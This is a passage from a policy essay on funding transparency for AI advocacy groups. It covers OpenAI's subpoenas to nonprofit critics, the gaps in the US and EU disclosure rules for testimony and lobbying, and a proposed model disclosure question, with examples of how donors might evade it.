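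OpenAI's reason was that competitors might secretly be paying its critics. Kwon said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a "commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". According to The Decoder, the company's lawyer Ann O'Leary told the *San Francisco Standard* that the question was whether the groups' backers held stakes in competitors worth billions of dollars. Kwon defended the broad wording by saying that lawyers usually start with wide requests and then negotiate over what the other side will hand over.

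The groups denied the suspected links. Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. In Field (2025), *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Midas Project founder Tyler Johnston suggested that Musk was unlikely to be funding his group, since its public tax return showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

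These denials cover Musk, and in some cases Meta, but O'Leary's question was broader. A group could truthfully deny any connection with Musk and still have a donor with a large stake in Anthropic. Michael Page, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned with several of the groups, replied that Encode's brief to the court included information about its funding and that three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case. In his view, their criticism of OpenAI's restructuring was what they had in common.

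The demands took the groups' time and money even before anyone complied. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston said he later tried to buy legal insurance for the Midas Project and that every insurer turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. That is his own account, but insurers have an obvious reason to avoid a tiny group that has already received legal demands from a very large company.

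A judge also thought OpenAI was asking for too much. The court had allowed the company to seek evidence about Musk's attempt to buy it, but in August 2025 the judge said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was trying to obtain under that permission. Koenig (2025) reported on 29 August, in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*, that a magistrate judge had blocked further requests about the bid and Meta's part in it for the time being. That order did not decide whether the subpoenas to the nonprofits were lawful.

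OpenAI seems to have learned little. Encode objected to the demands for private communications and did not hand them over. Kwon said in October that most of the company's questions remained unanswered and that the period for gathering evidence had closed. OpenAI completed its restructuring that month. In May 2026 a jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). No public evidence shows that Musk was paying Encode or the Midas Project.

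OpenAI was entitled to wonder who was funding its critics, and it could have asked each group whether Musk, or anyone with a large stake in a competitor, had paid for its work. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk. If OpenAI didn't believe him, it could then have demanded records of gifts from particular people.

The demand for every message about a bill is much harder to justify. The messages could reveal which legislators, journalists and whistleblowers had spoken to Encode, and had little to do with whether Musk was paying it. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that the requests would be "chilling" and expensive to answer or fight. He suggested OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

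The subpoenas did not silence the groups that received them. Encode was still campaigning in 2026, and Calvin held back his story until the governor had signed Senate Bill 53 only because he did not want to distract from the bill. Any deterrent effect on others is harder to see, because a foundation that quietly decides not to fund an AI watchdog leaves no record of its decision. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported that the subpoenas had helped unsettle nonprofit and foundation leaders.

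OpenAI was a private party to a lawsuit, not a government requiring groups to disclose their donors. A disclosure law would require the same limited information from every group, whatever its views, and would not require its emails. However, a law that made every donor's name public would give companies free access to the lists that OpenAI failed to obtain, and the groups would have no chance to object before a judge.

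### Who bears the cost

A company or billionaire that funds a policy group risks bad publicity. When Greg Brockman's employees objected to his gift to Leading the Future, he decided not to give more. That was unpleasant for him, but disclosure is supposed to let people respond to how donors use their money. Wealthy donors can also receive death threats, as the Kochs did, but they can afford guards and lawyers.

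An engineer who gives $500 to a group that criticises their employer has much more to lose and much less influence. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on mission alignment, began his public criticism of the subpoenas by saying he was possibly risking his whole career. Kwon said OpenAI's staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation. Even so, a junior employee might reasonably be more afraid than Achiam, who was senior.

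Employers can easily find employees who give more than $200 to a federal political committee, because the FEC lists these donors in public records that anyone can search by employer. If the OpenAI employees who planned to support the Guardrails Alliance each gave more than that, their managers could find all their names in a few minutes. The same employees could give to a nonprofit such as Public First Action without appearing in any public record.

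A disclosure rule should set its threshold high enough to exclude gifts too small to plausibly change a group's advice. La Raja (2015) suggests concentrating on big donors and finding ways to give voters "partial but meaningful disclosure" without revealing private details. For example, an AI policy group could report that 60 employees of AI companies had given it a total of $30,000. This would tell an aide about the connection without revealing the donors' names to their employers.

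Exemptions from disclosure should cover the loss of a job as well as violence. Arizona's law lets donors stay anonymous only if they face a serious risk of physical harm, so it would not help an engineer who expected to be fired. When a large donor qualifies for an exemption, the group can still describe the donor's stake. A statement such as "An investor in several AI companies supplied 30% of our income" gives an aide most of the information they need to judge a brief.

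Working for an AI company should not be enough to exempt a donor from disclosure, because some people in the industry, like Dario Amodei, are rich enough to be major funders. An employee who gives $500,000 should be treated like any other donor of that amount, unless they can show that they are in danger.

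## Writing a disclosure rule for policy advice

None of the main disclosure rules in Washington or Brussels would require the brief that the aide received to name its funder. The rules are still useful evidence for anyone drafting a new one, because people have had years to comply with them or find ways around them.

### Three existing rules

The US House of Representatives' Truth in Testimony rule requires witnesses from outside government to disclose some of their funding before a hearing. The Lobbying Disclosure Act applies to people paid to lobby Congress or federal agencies. The EU Transparency Register lists organisations that lobby the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

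The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2026), the U.S. Code and a 2024 report by the European Court of Auditors. The penalties for lobbyists come from *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

| Rule | Who must answer | What it asks about funders | What can follow a failure to answer |
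|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in Testimony | Witnesses from outside government at House hearings | Federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, in the past 36 months, if they relate to the hearing | Some committees may exclude a witness who files no statement. A knowingly false answer is a crime. |
| Lobbying Disclosure Act | Paid lobbyists above a minimum income or expense | The client, and any other organisation that gives more than $5,000 a quarter for the lobbying and helps to run it | A civil penalty of up to $200,000, or up to five years in prison |
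| EU Transparency Register | Lobbyists who want certain meetings, passes or speaking slots | For groups that say they represent no commercial interest, anyone who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the budget | Removal from the register |

The House form has no question about private money. In March 2026 a cybersecurity fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank, entered "None" for federal grants, foreign payments and roles in other interested organisations. Nothing suggests that these answers were wrong, but the committee could not learn from them who paid for the institute's work. An AI company could fund a witness's entire salary without appearing on the form.

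Witnesses can also say they represent only themselves, in which case the rule covers payments to them but not to their employer. *How corporate, foreign influence creeps into Congress*, an article in the Quincy Institute's magazine Responsible Statecraft, found that 90 of 137 think tank witnesses had done this since 2021. One wrote that she represented her employer, then crossed it out and put herself. The 2026 form still lets witnesses choose between "Self" and "Organization".

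The words "related to the subject matter" give witnesses even more room to omit funding. Lytwynec, Sandoval and colleagues, student journalists at Boston University, described a hearing on Chinese and Russian influence in the Middle East. A CSIS witness discussed America's relations with Saudi Arabia but did not disclose the funding that CSIS had reported from Saudi Arabia and the UAE. CSIS said it had decided that the money did not relate to the hearing's subject. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* found that no Atlantic Council witness had listed a federal grant, although the council's annual report named six US government offices as major donors.

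Committees broke the rule as well. Between 2015 and 2018, 1,354 of the forms witnesses completed, nearly 17%, lacked the required question about foreign governments. Almost 700 covered only payments to the witness personally. The Financial Services Committee, which had hardly ever asked the question, began asking it in 2019 after the House moved to a standard form. After one hearing that year, a congressman told a reporter that he had not seen the witnesses' forms and that they probably wouldn't have changed his view.

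Lobbyists seem to comply fairly well with the routine parts of lobbying disclosure law. GAO checked a random sample of 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports. It learned much less about hidden backers. Four lobbyists in the sample said they had worked with an organisation that helped pay for and run the lobbying, and three of them had disclosed it. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and GAO had no outside source to check the lobbyists' answers against.

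The Act's duty to name the organisations behind a coalition is also limited. A coalition does not have to disclose information about individual donors, so an investor who personally paid for its lobbying could stay unnamed. Nor does it have to disclose how much a US organisation gave. It can leave a backer off the form if its website lists that backer as a member or contributor, unless the backer largely controls the lobbying. PolicyRisk's *§1603 Registration of Lobbyists* shows that this wording was still in force in September 2026.

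Prosecutors rarely punish anyone under the Act. They received 12,391 referrals for missing reports covering 2016 to 2025, and by December 2025 about 46% of the lobbyists referred had filed. Prosecutors reported no civil or criminal action in 2025.

The EU register has a gap that a drafter could easily copy by accident. Organisations choose their own category, and only those that say they represent no commercial interest have to name their funders. The European Court of Auditors found that 1,207 of 3,529 NGOs and similar bodies had said they represented their own or their members' interests, and so disclosed no funding. Some may have been right, but the auditors found no evidence that officials had systematically checked this for groups that registered before 2021.

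The main penalty is removal from the register, usually after a quality check or a missed update. An average of 990 lobbyists a year were removed between 2019 and 2022, but only six removals followed a complaint and an investigation. According to CDE Almería's *Lobbying lawmakers*, the European Ombudsman found that the register's staff had failed to investigate meaningfully. The auditors wanted regular checks of every registrant. The EU institutions were due to review the register by July 2025.

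### Whether asking changes what people disclose

The best evidence that a specific question gets witnesses to disclose their funders comes from two House committees. The Armed Services Committee asks witnesses about money from military contractors. When a Hudson Institute fellow testified there about drones, he named Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and General Atomics as funders. The Foreign Affairs Committee does not ask about this money, and according to Responsible Statecraft, think tanks that testified there from 2021 to 2024 had received at least $20 million from the top 100 contractors, none of which their witnesses disclosed.

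Checking disclosures against other records also helps. GAO compared 160 of lobbyists' political contribution reports with federal election records and found that 14 had omissions. The lobbyists amended all 14 after GAO told them, although one correction was incomplete. GAO could check the reports only because a second public record existed, and policy groups' donors seldom appear in such a record.

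These examples concern what people disclosed. They don't show that anyone gave different advice, or that a think tank turned down money to avoid reporting it.

Disclosure rules may also push money into less visible channels, but the evidence for this is thin. The climate groups' growing reliance on donor-advised funds and the answers to La Raja's survey are both consistent with the idea, but neither shows a donor moving a gift to avoid disclosure. A different kind of rule led one AI company to give indirectly. Federal contractors may not spend on federal elections, and Transformer reported that Perplexity, a federal contractor, gave its $100,000 to Leading the Future through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI. A disclosure rule should therefore cover AI companies' affiliates, because one that mentions only "AI companies" would miss a gift like that.

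### The drafter's choices

The drafter first has to decide what triggers disclosure. Testimony is the easiest trigger, because a committee already collects a form from each witness and can add a question. But that trigger would not cover the aide's brief, which arrived without a witness a few days before a vote.

A rule based on meetings would miss the brief too. The EU institutions require registration only for meetings with some of their most senior people, and don't count emails or unscheduled calls. Germany's law also covers the staff of members of parliament, on the assumption that advice given to staff will reach the member. Paid lobbying alone is a poor trigger for disclosure. US law doesn't count people as lobbyists if they spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying, which probably excludes many think tank researchers.

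The rule could sensibly apply to any organisation with paid staff that testifies or gives written advice on a particular bill. This would cover the brief against AI audits but not a resident who writes a letter. Courts have not yet tested a law that compels disclosure for briefs, so a committee would take less legal risk if it asked the disclosure question as its own practice and imposed only a mild consequence on organisations that don't answer.

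Who sees funders' names matters as much as who has to disclose them. If only a regulator receives the names, the aide reading the brief still won't know who funded it. If only the committee receives them, rivals and journalists can't check the disclosures, and official checks have been weak in both Washington and Brussels. The names of large funders should therefore be public, preferably on the first page of the brief, where a busy reader will notice them. The government should not collect small donors' names, because any list it holds could leak.

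The EU requires a group to name a donor only if the gift exceeds both €10,000 and 10% of the group's budget. A group with a budget of €20 million could therefore leave out someone who gave €1.9 million. A better rule would require groups to name anyone who gave $100,000 or more in a year, and anyone who gave at least $10,000 if that was 5% or more of the group's income. A group with an income of $100,000 would then name donors who gave at least $10,000. The threshold would be $50,000 for a group with an income of $1 million and $100,000 for one with $20 million. These figures are a judgement, and a legislature could reasonably choose others. Some donors will give just under any threshold, so the rule should count related people and companies as a single donor.

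A rule that requires a group to name only the last organisation that handled the money is easy to follow, but donors can evade it almost as easily by giving through an intermediary. Requiring the original source, as Arizona does for election spending, is more useful, but the group may not know it. The drafter can require the group to disclose what it knows, ask the intermediary in writing, and report the reply. If the intermediary refuses to answer, the group can comply by reporting the refusal, which is still useful to an aide.

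A disclosure rule should include a separate question about shares in AI companies. On the House form, witnesses state whether they are a director, officer or adviser of an interested organisation, which would identify a board member of an AI company but not someone with $50 million of its stock. Many people own a little of several AI companies through pension or index funds, so the question should cover only large direct holdings. A group can't be expected to know its donors' investments, but it can report what it knows about its largest funders, and witnesses can report their own holdings.

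Someone also has to decide which donors face enough danger, or enough risk to their jobs, to be exempt. If groups could exempt their own donors, they might claim that every donor who preferred privacy was in danger. A nonpartisan clerk could review the evidence instead, without keeping a record of the donor's name.

The last choice is what should happen when someone refuses to disclose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules that Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), five House committees, including Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, already have rules that let them exclude a witness who files no statement. The Armed Services chair needs the senior minority member's agreement to do this, which makes it harder to use the power against one side.

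Excluding a witness also deprives legislators of what the witness knows. A group that refuses to name its donors may have found a real error in the bill. Giving its brief lower priority can have a similar effect, since an aide with two days to read may never get to it. The committee could instead label the brief "Large funders not disclosed", which would alert readers and still let them use it. It should apply the same label to every group that declines to name its donors, whichever side the group takes, and exclude only witnesses who knowingly give a false answer.

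### What groups disclose voluntarily

Some organisations already go further than the rules require. The Brookings Institution tells its scholars to make clear to Congress that their views are personal, but it also publishes a list of its funders for use with their testimony. This is a practical way to handle the "Self" box on the House form, because scholars can speak independently and still disclose who funds their employer. If the list is long, though, a reader may not be able to tell which funders have a stake in the hearing.

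Transparify, a nonprofit project, rated think tanks from zero to five stars on how much their websites revealed about their funding. The highest ratings went to those that named their donors and showed how much each had given. These ratings save an aide some searching and give think tanks a reason to disclose more. But they measure openness, so a think tank with a single corporate funder could earn five stars by naming the funder and the amount it gave.

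Other groups limit what they accept. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to their models and credits for using them. A promise to refuse company money removes one kind of dependence, but it may still allow free services or gifts from executives, investors and employees, so an aide should ask what the promise covers.

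Voluntary schemes reach only the groups that choose to join, and the group that sent the aide's brief had no donor list at all.

### Current proposals and the case against them

Most proposals about AI money concern elections. The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger transparency rules that make the money easier to trace, better enforcement of super PACs' independence from candidates, and eventually an end to unlimited election spending. Transformer likewise criticized Public First Action over money that reached super PACs. It said funding transparency was arguably not vital for such nonprofits' educational events and polling.

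That view makes sense for voters, who seldom see a policy brief. It makes less sense for the aide, because a nonprofit that spends nothing on elections can still write the text that a committee adopts. The Campaign Legal Center's reforms would not necessarily reveal who paid for that text.

Ideas from a February 2026 hearing on foreign influence in nonprofits would go further. A witness quoted in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Six Key Moments* (2026) suggested that the IRS ask nonprofits about the "ultimate beneficial owner" behind contributions above some threshold. Jewish Insider (2026) reported that Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a witness for the Democrats, agreed that tax reporting needed reform. He also urged Congress to revive the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections name donors of $10,000 or more. Both sides were mainly worried about foreign money,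 but asking about the original source of contributions would expose domestic donors too.

Responsible Statecraft calls on the House to close the "personal capacity" loophole in its disclosure rule for testimony and to ask witnesses about private funders with an interest in a committee's work. It also reports a proposal by two policy researchers, Daniel Schuman and Zach Graves, to let the House Ethics Committee decide whether a witness has broken the rule and bar offenders from testifying again. It notes that the Senate does not ask its witnesses for such disclosures.

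An earlier attempt at reform had support on the right. In 2021 the Republican Jim Banks introduced a resolution to widen disclosure of foreign funding, and Mike Johnson, later the Speaker, was among its 40 co-sponsors. Axios' *First look* (2021) expected the resolution to bring out new information about some think tanks, although many already listed their foreign funders. The resolution would have barred witnesses who knowingly and wilfully failed to comply, but LegiList records no House vote to adopt it.

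Opponents of disclosure mainly argue that donor lists invite harassment and discourage giving. More than a dozen states, including Mississippi, Oklahoma and Missouri, have passed donor-privacy laws that go beyond the federal courts' protections. These laws generally bar state agencies from demanding or releasing information that identifies a nonprofit's supporters, and officials who break them may face criminal penalties. Many of the laws exempt campaign finance or lobbying reports.

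A drafter in a state whose privacy law bars agencies from demanding or releasing donors' names needs to check whether the law counts the legislature and its committees as agencies. Making the disclosure question voluntary may avoid the ban on demanding names, but the ban on releasing them could still apply to any answers the committee keeps. If it does, the legislature would have to amend the law or let the advocacy group publish the names itself.

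The privacy argument is weaker against a rule that requires a group to name only its largest funders, exempts funders who are in danger, and lets the group decline to name any if it accepts a label.

A more practical objection is that disclosure can be burdensome. Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told Lytwynec and colleagues that a form can do only so much and should not overload witnesses with paperwork. He suggested 10 to 15 minutes of questions about conflicts of interest before the testimony begins. That would let a committee's lawyer follow up on a vague answer, but it would not help with a brief submitted without a witness. A short form with a follow-up call would work for both testimony and briefs.

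### A model question

The following draft puts these choices together. A committee could use it for witnesses and for written briefs.

> Please answer for the organisation that employs you or that you represent, even if the views are your own. (1) Who gave the organisation at least $100,000, or at least $10,000 if that was 5% or more of its income, in this financial year or either of the last two? Count related donors as one. State each amount and the organisation's total income. You may leave out gifts that the donor restricted in writing to unrelated subjects. (2) If any of this money came through a fund, a company or another organisation, who gave it originally? If you do not know, say whom you asked and when. (3) Has an AI company, its affiliate, or anyone you know to hold more than $1 million of shares directly in an AI company given the organisation an amount that meets the threshold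 in question 1, for any purpose? Do you hold such shares? (4) Did any funder commission this advice, see a draft or have a right to change it? If the clerk has agreed that naming a funder would be dangerous, describe the funder's stake instead.

The rule exempts gifts restricted to other work because a think tank shouldn't have to name its malaria donors when it testifies about AI. General support counts because a group can spend it on anything. A gift from an AI company counts whatever its purpose, because a group that relies on the company to fund its malaria work may not want to offend it.

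Suppose three groups send briefs on the AI audit bill. An institute gets 40% of its income from an AI company, a campaign gets most of its money from one donor-advised fund, and an association has 4,000 donors who give an average of $75 each. Their honest answers for the latest year might look like this.

| Question | Institute | Campaign | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $3 million | $800,000 | $300,000 |
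| Large funders | The AI company, $1.2 million | The fund's sponsor, $500,000 | None |
| Original source | The company | "We don't know. We asked the sponsor on 3 March and it declined to say." | Does not apply |
| Stake in AI companies | Yes, the company itself | "None that we know of" | "None above those amounts" |
| Control over the advice | "The company saw a draft but could not change it." | "The sponsor had no role." | None |

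The institute could try to hide the company by having 13 of the company's subsidiaries give about $92,000 each, which would keep each gift below $100,000 and below 5% of the institute's income. The question requires the institute to count related givers as one, so answering "none" would be false. The public copy of the institute's tax return would later show 13 gifts of nearly the same size, which should prompt the aide to ask whether the givers are connected. Before then, the aide could ask the institute how many gifts of more than $50,000 it received.

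A simpler way to evade the rule is for the company's founder to give the $1.2 million personally. But the institute would then have to name the founder, and the answer to the question about shares would reveal the founder's connection to the company.

The easiest way for the campaign to evade the question is to claim that it does not know its donor. The aide can ask whom the campaign approached for the money and whether the sponsor's grant letter names the account, as such letters often do. If the campaign hired staff for the project before the $500,000 arrived, somebody probably told it to expect the grant. But some donors do give anonymously through these funds, so if the campaign's answers are consistent, the aide should record the original source as unknown and use the base rate for undisclosed funders.

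The association might boast of its 4,000 donors while one investor pays most of its costs. Suppose the investor gave $1.2 million of the association's $1.5 million income. Its tax return would eventually show the total and one very large unnamed gift. Even before then, the aide could work out that 4,000 gifts averaging $75 come to only $300,000, so an office with 12 paid staff must have another source of money.

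A determined investor could hide better than that by secretly repaying 60 friends who each give the association $4,900. The gifts would total $294,000, but each would fall below the thresholds in both the model question and the tax return. The association might not know about the repayments, and the aide would probably find out only if one of the 60 told somebody.
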